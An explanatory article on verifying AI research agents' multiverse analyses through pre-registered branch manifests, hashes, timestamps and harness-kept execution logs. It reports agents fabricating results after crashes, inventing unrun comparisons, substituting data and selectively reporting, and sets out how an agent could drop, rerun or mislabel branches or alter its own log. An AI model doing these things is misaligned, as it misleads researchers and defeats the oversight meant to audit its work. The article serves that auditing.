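# Checking that a reported multiverse analysis matches the analyses that were run

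## What a full multiverse report claims and how it can differ from the runs

A multiverse analysis answers one research question by running every defensible version of the analysis and reporting all the results. Researchers devised it because the data rarely determine which cases to leave out, how to measure the outcome, what to control for or which statistical model to fit, so the analyst has to choose. Short et al. (2026), a guide to the method for several disciplines, observes that such choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. An ordinary paper shows the results of only one or a few sets of choices, so readers cannot see what the other sets would have given or whether the analyst tried them.

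Running a full multiverse used to take more labour than most research teams could spare. AI research agents, systems that write and run analysis code and report the findings with little human direction, have made it cheap. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents build and run multiverses for ten studies from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 a study. Agents can also quickly run many analyses and keep only the most flattering, which is why *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) recommends multiverse reporting alongside any AI-generated analysis. That remedy works only if the reported set matches the analyses the agent ran, but the reader sees a table of results written by that same agent.

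### Choices, branches and the share that supports the claim

Each decision in an analysis is a choice, and each defensible way of making it is an option. A branch, also called a "specification" or a "universe", combines one option for every choice. The grid is the set of all branches.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes a closely related procedure in three steps. The analyst first lists the reasonable specifications, those that fit the theory, should be statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. (Taking the logarithm of x + 1 and of x + 1.1 would count as duplicates.) The analyst then runs them all and plots the estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. Finally, the analyst tests statistically whether the set of results as a whole differs from what chance would give.

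They tried this on a published finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. The supplement to the later journal version, *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), lists the choices, which look small. They include whether to keep every storm or drop the one or two deadliest, whether to rate a name's femininity on an 11-point scale or just as male or female, and whether to fit a model designed for counts or an ordinary regression on the logarithm of deaths. Combining the choices gave 1,728 specifications. Feminine names went with more deaths in 1,704 of them, but the result was also statistically significant in only 37, with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if names made no difference. The journal had printed four critical letters, each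 with its own preferred analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues pointed out that it could have printed nearly 1,700 such letters based on the nonsignificant specifications, and 37 replies based on the significant ones.

The usual summary of a multiverse is the share of branches that support the claim. If the claim predicts a positive effect, and branch c gives an estimate b with a p-value p, the share over N branches is

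$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{b_c > 0\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{p_c < 0.05\}$$

where each indicator **1** equals one if its condition holds and zero if not. For the hurricanes the share is 37 of 1,728, or 2%. To judge that number, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set. In 425 of the 500 they found at least 37 significant results, so the real data looked no different from chance. Some 864,000 estimates stand behind that one comparison, far more than any reader could check by eye.

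The share is a crude measure, and a share of 25% does not mean that the claim has a 25% probability of being true. Gao and Xiao, who also use it, note that it is purely descriptive, does not correct for the number of tests, and counts every branch equally, however similar the branches are. It also leaves out any option that nobody thought of.

A faithful report gives the results of the grid as the agent ran it, even if the grid was poorly chosen. Judging which options belong in a sound grid takes expertise in the subject, and Simonsohn and colleagues expect competent experts to disagree.

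### An example with 192 branches

In an invented study, a school authority wants to know whether a tutoring programme raised test scores, and gives a research agent the pupils' records. The agent faces four choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Sample filter | all pupils; without those who changed school; without those often absent; without either group |
| Outcome | mathematics score; reading score; average of the two |
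| Controls | none; last year's score; last year's score and family income; both of these and class size |
| Estimator | linear regression; regression that compares pupils only within schools; matching each tutored pupil to a similar untutored one; weighting the untutored pupils to resemble the tutored |

The grid has 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 192 branches. A branch supports the claim if tutored pupils score higher and the p-value is below 0.05. Suppose an honest run gives 48 supportive branches and 144 others, so 25% support the claim. The grid size and the share of supportive branches are realistic, since they match the median grid size and average share in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026).

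Some branches contain a random step. For instance, a weighting branch may get its p-value from a bootstrap. The computer builds 1,000 new data sets by drawing pupils at random from the original data, adjusted so that tutoring has no effect, and counts how many of them give an estimate as extreme as the real one. Another round of draws gives a slightly different count.

### Dropped, repeated, altered and invented results

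A reader who accepts the figure of 25% makes four assumptions, any of which can be false while the others are true: that the table contains all 192 branches, that nobody reran a branch because they disliked its first result, that the code and data behind each number match its label, and that each number came from an actual run.

Dropping branches is the simplest discrepancy. If the agent leaves out 64 of the 144 unsupportive branches, the share becomes 48 of 128, or 37.5%. Anyone who knows that the grid should have 192 rows will notice the gap. But if the 64 missing branches are exactly those that use the reading score, the rest form a complete grid of 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 branches, and only someone who knew that the plan included reading scores could tell that branches were missing. Unsupportive results can cluster under one outcome measure like this. In one of the ten management-journal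 studies, Gao and Xiao found that the conclusion survived in 58% of the specifications with the published outcome definition and in 2% of those with an alternative.

If 12 unsupportive branches crash and produce no estimate, the supportive share of the rest is 48 of 180, or 26.7%. That figure is legitimate as long as the report lists the 12 failures, so that readers can tell crashed branches from omitted ones. Gao and Xiao listed 256 failed specifications in their finance study.

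Repeating branches leaves the number of rows unchanged. Suppose that the agent reruns 20 unsupportive branches, with fresh random draws each time, until every one supports the claim. The table still has 192 rows, but the share supporting the claim is now 68 of 192, or 35.4%. The number of reruns needed depends on how close each branch is to the cutoff. If a branch's p-value would settle at 0.055 with unlimited resampling, then with 1,000 resamples it falls below 0.05 by chance in a little over a fifth of attempts. Twenty such branches would need about 90 reruns, which an agent can do unattended. With 10,000 resamples, the chance falls to about one in 75. More resampling therefore makes this kind of manipulation harder, but it doesn't help with branches where the randomness enters elsewhere, such as in a random split of the data. An agent can also combine dropping and repeating. If it drops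 the same 64 branches and reruns 20 of the remaining unsupportive ones until they support the claim, the share rises from a quarter to 68 of 128, or just over half.

A result is altered when the code or the data behind it differ from its label. Suppose that the 48 branches labelled as controlling for last year's score and family income ran with no controls. If the version without controls supports the claim in 20 of its 48 branches, and the labelled version would have done so in 8, the report shows 60 supportive branches of 192 (31.3%) instead of 48 (25%). Every row is present and every number comes from a real run. A reader might notice that two blocks of the table are identical, but that doesn't prove an error, since two different filters sometimes select the same cases. One of the grids in Gao and Xiao's study of the management journal had 168 cells and only 159 distinct estimates. In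 the same project, an agent mislabelled an invalid permutation procedure as a randomization test. Its output would have looked plausible, and a second agent caught the problem only by reviewing the code.

A report can contain invented results, which no run produced. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, treats the fabrication of outputs that nobody computed as a different mechanism from the misuse of real computations. The difference matters for checking because an invented row has no code to review. Invented results don't necessarily make the claim look better supported. Suppose that the agent finishes 150 branches, of which 36 support the claim, then runs out of time and fills in the other 42 rows with plausible values, 12 of them supportive. The report shows 48 of 192, which is the correct share even though 42 of the rows are invented. Copying is a borderline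 case, because a copied number comes from a run, but another agent's. In trial runs where Gao and Xiao had not yet isolated their agents from one another, some agents found and copied other agents' outputs.

### Error, carelessness and selection

Any of these discrepancies can come from honest error, careless reporting, or someone or something selecting for a better-looking result. How strong a check has to be depends on the cause.

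Honest errors are common in agents' code. Across Gao and Xiao's ten studies, their reviewing agents recorded five problems serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones, most of them ordinary engineering faults. A fairly weak check can catch these errors because nobody has tried to hide them. The checker can assume the agent's own files are genuine, count the rows, read the code and rerun a few branches. But the check itself may be faulty. In the finance study, two incomplete grids passed an automatic completeness test before Gao and Xiao discarded them.

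Careless reporting misstates sound runs, for example when somebody copies a number from an old version of the table or leaves out the failed branches without a note. According to Ashton, analysts who work through a chat with an AI system are especially prone to a form of this called "invisible forking". A new specification takes seconds, the system does not retain or mention the earlier ones, and the conversation makes each attempt feel like a refinement of the last. By default, no record of the attempts survives. In these cases the checker cannot rely on the analyst's memory and needs a record that software makes automatically at the time of each run. Generating the report from the results files with a script also avoids errors from copying by hand.

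Detecting selection requires more, because whoever is selecting has a reason to defeat the check. The evidence, such as the log and the list of branches, has to be stored where the agent cannot change it, and some of it has to be recorded before the first result exists. Selection can happen even if no person is cheating and the agent has no plan to select. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents choosing which of 100 logged specifications to report leaned towards a belief stated in their instructions, though nobody had asked them for a particular answer.

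The table seldom shows whether branches are missing by accident or because someone deliberately omitted them. For example, a missing file of reading scores would crash all 64 reading branches out of the 192. If none of those branches supported the claim, the table would be exactly the same as if someone had left them out on purpose. If 64 branches went missing at random, the chance that all of them would be unsupportive is below four in a billion, but this doesn't prove selection, because faults in code don't remove branches at random.

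Strong checks do not make weaker ones redundant. Even with a tamper-proof log, someone still has to read the code, because the log will record a mislabelled analysis under its wrong label.

### Hashes, signatures, seeds, logs and environments

A content hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and changing a single digit in the file changes the code. If the school authority keeps the hash of the pupils' records, anyone who later receives a copy can compute its hash and check whether the two match. A match shows that the copy has the same contents as the original file, but not that the original records were correct.

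A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. An agent that holds a key can sign a false table, so how much a signature can be trusted depends on who controls the key.

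A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. Computers produce "random" draws by a fixed rule, so the same seed in the same software gives the same draws and hence the same bootstrap. Recording the seed makes a random branch repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the agent tried nine other seeds first. Gao and Xiao therefore had the seed recorded before any estimate in a grid existed.

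A log is a time-ordered record of what ran. A useful entry for one of the 192 branches would include the start time, the command, the hashes of the code and data, the seed, the output, and whether the run finished or crashed. The log's value as evidence depends on who can write to it and whether a run can happen without being logged.

The software environment is all the software the code relies on: the operating system, the programming language and the add-on packages, including the version of each. A new version of a statistics package may change a default setting or a rounding rule, so the same script can give a different estimate. Researchers often pack the environment into a container, a bundle that another computer can run as it is. Without a container, or at least a list of versions, a reader who reruns a branch and gets a different number cannot tell whether the report is wrong or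 the software has changed.

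## Fixing the list of branches before any result exists

Suppose the agent in the tutoring study reports a table of 128 branches and says it dropped none. If nobody wrote down the plan beforehand, the agent can define the grid as whatever the table contains, which would make its claim true of any table. But if a list of all 192 branches existed before the first result, anyone can compare it with the table and show that the claim is false because 64 reading branches are missing.

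Formal work on multiverses takes such a list for granted. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), for example, starts from a fixed, finite set of specifications, which the researcher usually draws up before the analysis. Many researchers already preregister their studies by lodging a dated analysis plan with a public registry in advance. But as *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) observed, such a plan commits them to a single analysis and leaves the rest of the multiverse unexplored. To commit to the whole grid, as Gao and Xiao did in their finance study before estimating anything, an analyst needs a manifest, a file that lists every planned branch by an identifier. The analyst fixes this file before running any branch.

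### From a list of options to a manifest

The analyst first writes down the options for each choice and has software combine them. The Python package *multiversum*, available on PyPI, keeps the options in a file separate from the analysis code, so the analyst can easily freeze them without freezing the code.

*The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* (Short, Inceler and colleagues, 2025) presents SMART, a web application for registering multiverse analyses. Users enter every option within the scope of the study, including those they expect to reject, then mark each as defensible or not and can add their reasons. If an option is missing from the final analysis, a reader can see whether the analysts rejected it or never thought of it. SMART generates all combinations of the defensible options, lets users delete some, and exports the result as spreadsheet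 files and a PDF. It leaves timestamping to existing registries. Its developers recommend it for up to about a hundred branches, so the tutoring grid, with 192, is already on the large side. They are building a second application for grids of thousands. The online version, META-REP's *Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool*, can also combine the steps in every possible order. The tutoring grid's four choices have 24 orders, so using that setting would turn its 192 branches into 4,608.

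Some combinations cannot run, and the analyst removes them by a written rule that refers only to the options and never to the results. In the tutoring study, matching and weighting need at least one characteristic to compare pupils on. Suppose the plan has both methods always use the pupil's year group, so they work even without other controls and all 192 combinations are possible. Without that provision, a rule removing matching and weighting wherever the controls are "none" would remove 24 branches (4 × 3 × 1 × 2) and leave 168. Anyone who applied the rule to the full grid would get the same 168 branches.

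Several packages support such rules. MU Collective's *multiverse*, for the statistical language R, lets analysts declare which combinations they allow. *The Comet Toolbox*, written for research on brain networks, generates a separate script for each combination the rules allow. In an example from its documentation, *Multiverse integration*, one rule removes every combination in which four settings are all zero, and the software prints how many it removed (16 of 256) and which ones.

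The Comet Toolbox can also blank out an option that doesn't affect a branch and then merge branches that become identical. Merging changes the number of rows, so the manifest has to show the grid after merging. For instance, if the tutoring plan added a choice between one and three matches per pupil, it would affect only the 48 matching branches. The 384 combinations would include 144 duplicates, leaving 240 branches.

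Using data to prune branches is riskier. SMART has an optional second stage in which users set a quality criterion, such as measurement error, run all the branches on perhaps a tenth of the participants, and keep the branches that meet a threshold. At this stage they are supposed to compute only the criterion, not the effect they are studying. But they compute it outside SMART and type in the values, so a reader has to trust that they followed this rule.

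Each remaining branch then needs an identifier. It is safer to build this from the branch's options than to use running numbers, which change for every later branch when an option is inserted. For example, F3-O2-C4-E1 could stand for the third sample filter (excluding pupils who are often absent), the second outcome (reading), the fourth set of controls and the first estimator (linear regression).

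The analyst also needs to set a standard format for the file, including the order of rows and columns, the character encoding and the way of writing numbers. Otherwise, a reader who rebuilt the list with the same 192 branches in a different order, or with different line endings, would get a different hash.

Most grids are small enough to list in full in the manifest. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) puts the median multiverse in the thousands of scripts. But *IPMAN* (2026) cites one in political science with 3.6 billion specifications, and at 20 characters per identifier that list would take up 72 gigabytes. For a grid of that size, the analyst can instead register the options, the removal rule, the script that generates the list and the expected number of branches. If the agent will run only a random sample of the branches, the manifest must also fix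 the random seed so that the agent can't redraw until it gets a flattering sample.

### Registering the hash

Next, the analyst computes the manifest's hash and deposits it with a third party, such as a public registry or a timestamping service. The hash fixes the list without revealing it, so the team can keep its plans private for now. However, an agent could register the hashes of ten different manifests, run everything, and later reveal only the manifest that suits the results. Publishing the full manifest on a page that shows all of the project's registrations makes this much harder.

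*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) documents to the second how its plan was fixed before its main run began. The study, which is not a multiverse analysis, tested whether language models re-check inherited notes that have gone out of date. Its main run was planned as 1,800 episodes, with 25 repetitions of 12 conditions on each of six models. Nakayashiki listed the hashes of 23 files in a manifest, including the prompts, hypotheses, exclusion rules, model list and analysis script. At 23:05:06 on 25 August 2026, Nakayashiki submitted the manifest to OpenTimestamps, a service that combines many users' hashes and writes the result into the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that is very hard to rewrite. At 23:06:19, Nakayashiki added a registration record containing the manifest's hash to version control, software that keeps the dated history of a set of files. The program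 that ran the experiment could not start without that record, and it wrote the first episode at 23:06:42. After the runs, Nakayashiki deposited the package on the Open Science Framework, a public research repository, and all 23 files matched the manifest.

The match shows that the prompts and scripts are the ones that existed before the run. It doesn't show that all 1,800 episodes are present, because this manifest lists files and not branches. Nakayashiki checked that separately by confirming that every condition had exactly 25 episodes per model and that no label or seed appeared twice. The runner won't start without a registration, which is a good safeguard against forgetting to register, but it proves little to outsiders because whoever controls the runner can also run a copy without the safeguard. Outsiders can verify only the external timestamp, and the blockchain entry may be later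 than the first results, because Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes and the first episode came 96 seconds after the submission.

Nakayashiki declines to call the deposit a preregistration because it came after the runs. For a corrected run and four further experiments, Nakayashiki deposited the full package in the repository first. Nakayashiki also downloaded the deposited copy and compared it byte for byte with the local one before the corrected run could start.

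Version control without an outside timestamp gives weaker evidence. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an AI agent choose its own research questions and carry out the studies. The agent committed its plans to version control before running the experiments that used them, and a reviewer model from a different company checked that the plans came before the results. But the dates in such a history come from the computer that made the entries, and anyone who controls it can change its clock or rewrite the history. An agent can also get its records wrong by accident. In three of the five runs, Fujimura's agent mistook an old instruction to resume work for a new one and gave itself as much as 260 seconds of extra time. Fujimura took all the reported times from another system's records instead.

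A timestamp proves that the list existed by a certain time, but not that nobody had already seen results. Nakayashiki ran a 48-episode pilot that preceded the manifest by 58 seconds. The paper discloses this and excludes the pilot's episodes, but the timestamp would look the same if it had done neither. In the tutoring study, an agent could run all 192 branches, notice that the reading results were weak, register a manifest of the other 128 branches and run those again. The reported identifiers would still match the manifest.

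Controlling access to the data protects better than the timestamp alone. If the school authority releases the test scores only after receiving the manifest's hash, no result based on them can predate the list. This is impossible when the data are already public, so the reader then needs other evidence about runs made before registration.

### Comparing planned and reported identifiers

Once the report exists, the completeness check is a comparison of sets. Let P be the set of identifiers in the manifest and n(i) the number of rows in the report with identifier i. The report is complete if

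$$n(i) = 1 \ \text{ for every } i \in P, \qquad n(i) = 0 \ \text{ for every } i \notin P$$

A short script can test this and list every exception. In the tutoring study, the exceptions might look like this:

| Exception | Example | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | F1-O2-C3-E4 is in the manifest but not in the report | the agent never ran the branch, or it ran the branch and left out the result |
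| Extra | F1-O4-C1-E1 is in the report, but the plan has only three outcomes | the agent added an outcome after registration, or mistyped the identifier |
| Duplicate | F2-O1-C3-E4 appears twice, with p-values of 0.055 and 0.048 | the agent ran the branch more than once, or gave one branch's label to another |

A row count can miss errors because missing and duplicate rows cancel out. If an agent deletes 20 unsupportive branches and enters 20 supportive ones twice, the table still has 192 rows, but the number of supportive rows rises from 48 (25%) to 68 (35.4%). Comparing the table's identifiers with the fixed list would show 20 missing and 20 duplicated.

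If all 64 missing identifiers contain O2, the agent has lost the reading score, whatever the reason. The manifest should state in advance which of two duplicate runs counts, normally the first to finish, and the report should show both.

Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, built this rule into a pipeline for AI agents. The agents reproduced findings from 20 cancer papers and then varied one analytical choice at a time. The pipeline fixes a plan, with an identifier for each comparison, before any of these comparisons runs. The agent that executes the plan must return every executable comparison exactly once "and no others", and check the identifiers against the plan before it finishes. Because the plan is fixed inside the pipeline, an outsider has to rely on the operators' word that it came before the results.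 The instructions also assign the final check to the agent that did the work, so a reader would do well to repeat it with separate software, and to test that software, for instance on a table with one row deliberately removed.

A written plan helps even when nobody automates the comparison. In one of Fujimura's runs, the reviewer noticed that the draft's abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The reviewer could tell that these conditions were missing only because the plan listed them, and the agent then added them.

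Checking that the reported identifiers match the planned ones doesn't verify the numbers reported with them. An agent could rerun a branch ten times and report only the last result, or invent a row for a planned identifier, and the check would still pass.

### Failed branches

A branch that crashes still needs its own row in the table, with its status and error message, and the report needs counts that add up, such as 192 planned, 180 completed and 12 failed. A combination that turns out to be unworkable during the run also counts as a failure, because calling it impossible afterwards would shorten the list of planned branches.

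If the summary counts only branches that produced an estimate, a failed branch changes the share just as a dropped one does. An agent could lose the 64 reading branches by leaving the reading scores out of the working folder, and every branch identifier would still be listed. Readers can judge such failures by the error messages. Sixty-four identical "file not found" errors point to a single missing file, which somebody can restore before rerunning the branches.

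Readers can also calculate how much the failed branches could have changed the result. With 48 supportive branches and 12 failures, the supportive share of the full grid would have been 25% if none of the failed branches had supported the claim and 31.3% if all of them had. With 64 failures, the share could have been anywhere from 25% to 58.3%, a range too wide for the headline figure to be very informative.

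The manifest should also fix what counts as a failure and how many times the agent may retry, since unlimited retries would let it repeat a branch until the result looked better. Nakayashiki allowed at most two retries per step, and only for connection or formatting errors. The first four runs made 10,800 successful model calls and needed five retries. A later experiment with ten more models produced 1,498 episodes and two errors, and the released archive contains all 1,500 files.

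Before execution, Liu and colleagues record a decision and a reason for every possible comparison, including those the pipeline will not run because the data are unavailable, the comparison doesn't apply or a reviewing model has rejected it on scientific grounds. They do not allow a missing or failed result to count as evidence that a finding is stable. If an agent stops without delivering its results file, it receives a message to continue. If the file is still missing, it receives a last message to stop analysing and record anything unfinished as unavailable, so that an agent that has run out of time has an alternative to inventing the remaining rows.

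### Amending the manifest openly

Plans also change for good reasons. An agent may discover that a variable means something other than its documentation suggests, or a reviewer may ask for another outcome. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* describes multiverse work as iterative and offers a dashboard of intermediate results so that analysts can spot problems before all the scripts finish. This saves time, but analysts who see partial results may revise the grid because of them.

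An open amendment leaves the old manifest in place and adds a new version. The new version includes the old one's hash, as in a hash chain, so that nobody can later substitute a different original. It also records which identifiers were added and removed, why, and which results already existed. The analyst registers it in the same way as the first. The report then gives the share of branches that support the claim in both the original and amended grids. For example, if a reviewer of the tutoring study asks for science scores, the grid gains 64 branches. If 40 of these support the claim, the report should give both the original 48 of 192 (25%) and the amended 88 of 256 (34.4%).

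*"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) models preregistered research in general as a process in which the researcher registers a set of specifications, observes the data, and then announces a second set that has none in common with the first. Keeping the two sets separate matters because the researcher may have used the data to choose the second.

Amendments made before any results exist do little harm. Nakayashiki amended the rules for a preliminary test of the models three times, but hashed and timestamped each change and made them all before freezing the experiment that depended on the test. Fujimura's preregistration named five runs, numbered 015 to 019, and excluded a pilot, run 014. After seeing the results of the first three preregistered runs, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and not to carry out run 019. The paper still reports five runs, so a reader would have to compare the run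 numbers with the preregistered list to see that 019 is missing and 014 was added. Fujimura discloses the change as a deviation and explains that the pilot used identical instructions, models and settings, but the pilot's result was already known when it replaced run 019.

Sometimes a planned analysis itself contains an error. Minutes after committing the analysis of one run, Nakayashiki found that a frozen prompt said a contract had three days left, although an earlier prompt implied eleven. The error made the measured effect smaller. Nakayashiki kept the original result, corrected the one faulty sentence, registered a new package, ran 900 fresh episodes and reported both effects, 61.3 and 73.3 percentage points, side by side. Reporting only the second figure would have replaced a planned result with a more flattering one, even though the correction was sound.

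## Execution logs kept outside the agent's control

The manifest lets a reader check which branches are in the report. The reader also needs an execution log of every run, including failures, to check the numbers reported for each branch and how many attempts it took.

### How often agents' papers disagree with their files

The measured mismatch rates come from agents that wrote whole research papers, not multiverse reports, and they vary widely between agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents the same 13 computer-science topics and three attempts at each, which produced 39 papers per agent. Two of the researchers compared each paper with its code, logs and results files. The paper disagreed with its files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.

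Some of these papers only got the settings wrong, for instance by describing a component that the code lacked. But Kimi Code also invented results and reported comparison methods it never ran, and Claude Code occasionally made up results when an experiment failed. Little of this was visible in the manuscripts. An AI reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. AI reviewers that could also open the files scored the same papers 0.85 points lower.

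Agents often fabricate results after their code crashes. In the tests for *MLR-Bench* (2025), which set agents open-ended machine-learning problems, execution logs showed that a coding agent had failed to run its experiment and had generated simulated results instead. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites that benchmark as finding fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of inspected cases. *PRBench* (2026), in which agents reproduce physics papers, gives no overall rate but describes a similar sequence in several tasks. The agent writes a plausible simulation, runs into errors or slow code, and then fills the output files using simplified formulas or fixed values. In one task, the plotting scripts bypassed the simulation and drew their curves from a formula with constants the agent had hard-coded.

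Newer agents do better, though unevenly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined 135 papers that nine agents wrote for the benchmark *Into the Unknown*. An AI judge had passed 21 of them for integrity. The best agent passed in 11 of its 15 attempts, and six agents never passed. These rates depend heavily on the judge, since a second judge, built on another company's model, passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample of 30.

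Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. The equivalent error in a multiverse analysis would be to print one branch's estimate under another branch's label, which is easy to do with 192 similar results files. A number that appears nowhere in the files may still be genuine, because the agent may have computed it without saving it. A log made during the run could settle such cases.

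Agents can also catch one another's errors. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results. The agent in charge, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. A reader who receives only that draft cannot tell whether anyone checked the results.

### What each entry must contain

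The log needs the following for each attempt at a branch. The example is a branch of the tutoring study that excludes pupils who changed school, uses the mathematics score, controls for last year's score and family income, and weights the untutored pupils.

| Field | Example | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and attempt number | F2-O1-C3-E4, attempt 2 | which planned branch this was, and how often the agent tried it |
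| Start and end | 14:03:11 to 14:03:52 | the order of the runs and how long each took |
| Command | the script's name and its settings | what the agent asked the computer to do |
| Input hashes | one each for the data and the script | whether two branches used the same files |
| Seed | 20411 | whether a second attempt used fresh random draws |
| Output hash | one for the results file | which file the reported number should come from |
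| Exit status | 0 | whether the program finished or crashed |

It is safer to log each attempt twice, once before the command starts and once after it ends. If the harness, the software that runs the agent's commands, logs a run only when it finishes, an agent can watch a bootstrap's running count, stop the program when the p-value looks unpromising, and leave no record of the run. With two entries, the stopped run appears as a start without an end. A retry gets a new attempt number and leaves the earlier entries in place. With no retries, the 192 branches produce 384 entries.

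Input hashes guard against data substitution, which Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found while looking for a different fault. They gave two automated research systems data in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were deliberately wrong, so a valid method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, exceeded that limit in five of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of those five. It had often used only part of the data or generated its own, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. An input hash would expose a substitute data file, but not a script that loads the right file and then uses half of it.

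A short run time can also raise suspicion, since a program that prints fixed values finishes faster than one that draws 1,000 bootstrap samples. But run time alone is weak evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Kimi Code had the most mismatches and spent the least time per paper, at 4.1 hours, though Codex, which had the fewest, took 6.8 hours, less than Claude Code's 13.

An exit status of zero means only that the program ended without reporting an error. The plotting scripts in *PRBench* could finish normally, and a complete, accurate log would then contain a made-up result.

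### Why the harness should write the log

A log that the agent writes is no more independent than the agent's report. An agent that invents a result can invent a matching log entry, and an honest agent can forget to log a run or get the details wrong, as Fujimura's agent did with its own running time.

The harness is better placed to keep the log because it runs the commands the model requests and returns the output. It can record every command that passes through it without the agent's help. The agent must also be unable to change the entries afterwards. The operator can run the agent's commands under a user account that can't write to the log, or have the harness send each entry straight to another machine.

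*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a working design of this kind in unusual detail. K-Dense BYOK is a free AI research assistant that runs on the researcher's own computer. All four authors work for the company that makes it, but the paper openly describes what the log misses.

The assistant's agent, Kady, can write files and run commands but has no tool for writing to the log. The application writes the log from the same stream of actions that drives the display. For each action, it adds one line with the tool, its inputs, the time, the model in use, and the files that the action read or wrote, each with its SHA-256 hash. It never changes existing lines.

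The difficulty is working out which files a command touched, because the application cannot see inside a running script. It compares the working folder before and after the command and labels each link between an action and a file according to how it knows about it:

- *Observed* means that a tool named the file, or that the comparison found a change which only this command could have made.
- *Inferred* means that a neighbouring action might have made the change.
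- *Declared* means that the model said it used the file and nothing else confirms it. The application never upgrades this label.

The application compares at most 20,000 files, hashes files of up to 512 MB, stores up to 4 KB of each action's inputs and records up to 200 file links per action. When an action exceeds a limit, the log includes a flag and, for file links, the number left out.

Suppose Kady ran all 192 branches of the tutoring study with one command that wrote a results file and an error file for each. The log could link at most 200 of those 384 files. It would also contain only one line for the entire multiverse, so a script that ran one branch ten times and kept the last result would look the same as one that ran it once. A harness meant to count attempts therefore has to start each branch with its own command.

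The log also has gaps in places where a large multiverse is likely to run. The application does not yet log work on rented cloud machines. When Kady delegates work to another agent, the application reconstructs the actions afterwards from that agent's own record, and if the second agent delegates to a third, the log misses the third agent's actions. The log also omits random seeds and the versions of the software libraries, although passing the seed as part of each command would record it.

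Kady has no tool for editing the log, but this is weaker protection than denying it permission to do so. The log is a plain text file in the project folder, and Kady's commands run with all the researcher's permissions, so the operating system would not stop a command from altering it. Running the commands under a separate user account without permission to edit the log would close this gap. We don't know how often the log misses something in practice. Brueckner and colleagues compared their assistant with two commercial platforms on 20 research tasks, but they scored the files each platform delivered and did not test the log.

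### Chaining the entries together

Shutting the agent out still leaves the person who runs the harness, who may want a flattering result just as much. A hash chain lets outsiders detect changes by either of them. Each entry gets a hash that depends on its own contents and on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. Using the manifest's hash as the chain's starting value, *h*₀, ties the log to the registered plan and shows that this chain began after the manifest existed.

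If somebody edits entry 57 of the 384 to point to a more favorable results file, anyone who recomputes hash 57 will get a different code from the one in the log. Hash 58 depends on hash 57, so it and every later hash will no longer match either. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

This test misses two kinds of tampering. The person who edited entry 57 can recompute all 328 hashes from there to the end in a fraction of a second, producing a valid chain. They can also delete entries from the end. If they delete the last 40, the remaining 344 still form a valid chain, and nothing in the file shows that there were ever more.

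Publishing the latest hash lets a reader detect whether the log was later rewritten or shortened. If an outside party holds hash 384, a reader can recompute the chain from the log and compare its last value with that hash. A rewritten chain ends in a different hash, and a shortened one ends before hash 384. A match means that the log has the same entries in the same order as when the hash was published.

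An operator who publishes only one hash, at the end of the project, can rewrite the log beforehand. If the harness instead publishes the latest hash after every branch, only the current branch's log entries can still be changed without detection. As with manifests, the hashes should go on one public page for the whole project, so that an operator cannot keep several chains and reveal only the best.

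### Merkle trees and public logs

To confirm a single entry, a reader who has only the last hash of a chain also needs every later entry. This is awkward if the entries are confidential. In the tutoring study, for example, error messages might contain pupils' names.

A Merkle tree lets a reader check one record without seeing the others. Suppose the harness combines the start and end of each attempt into one record, giving 192 records if there were no retries. It hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. Each round roughly halves the number of hashes, so this takes eight rounds. The operator publishes the final hash, called the root.

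To prove that F2-O1-C3-E4 is in the tree, the operator hands over its record and the hash it joined with in each round. That takes at most eight hashes, or 256 bytes. The reader recomputes the hashes up the tree and checks that the last one matches the published root. The proof grows slowly with the grid. A million records would need 20 hashes, and the political-science grid of 3.6 billion specifications would need 32.

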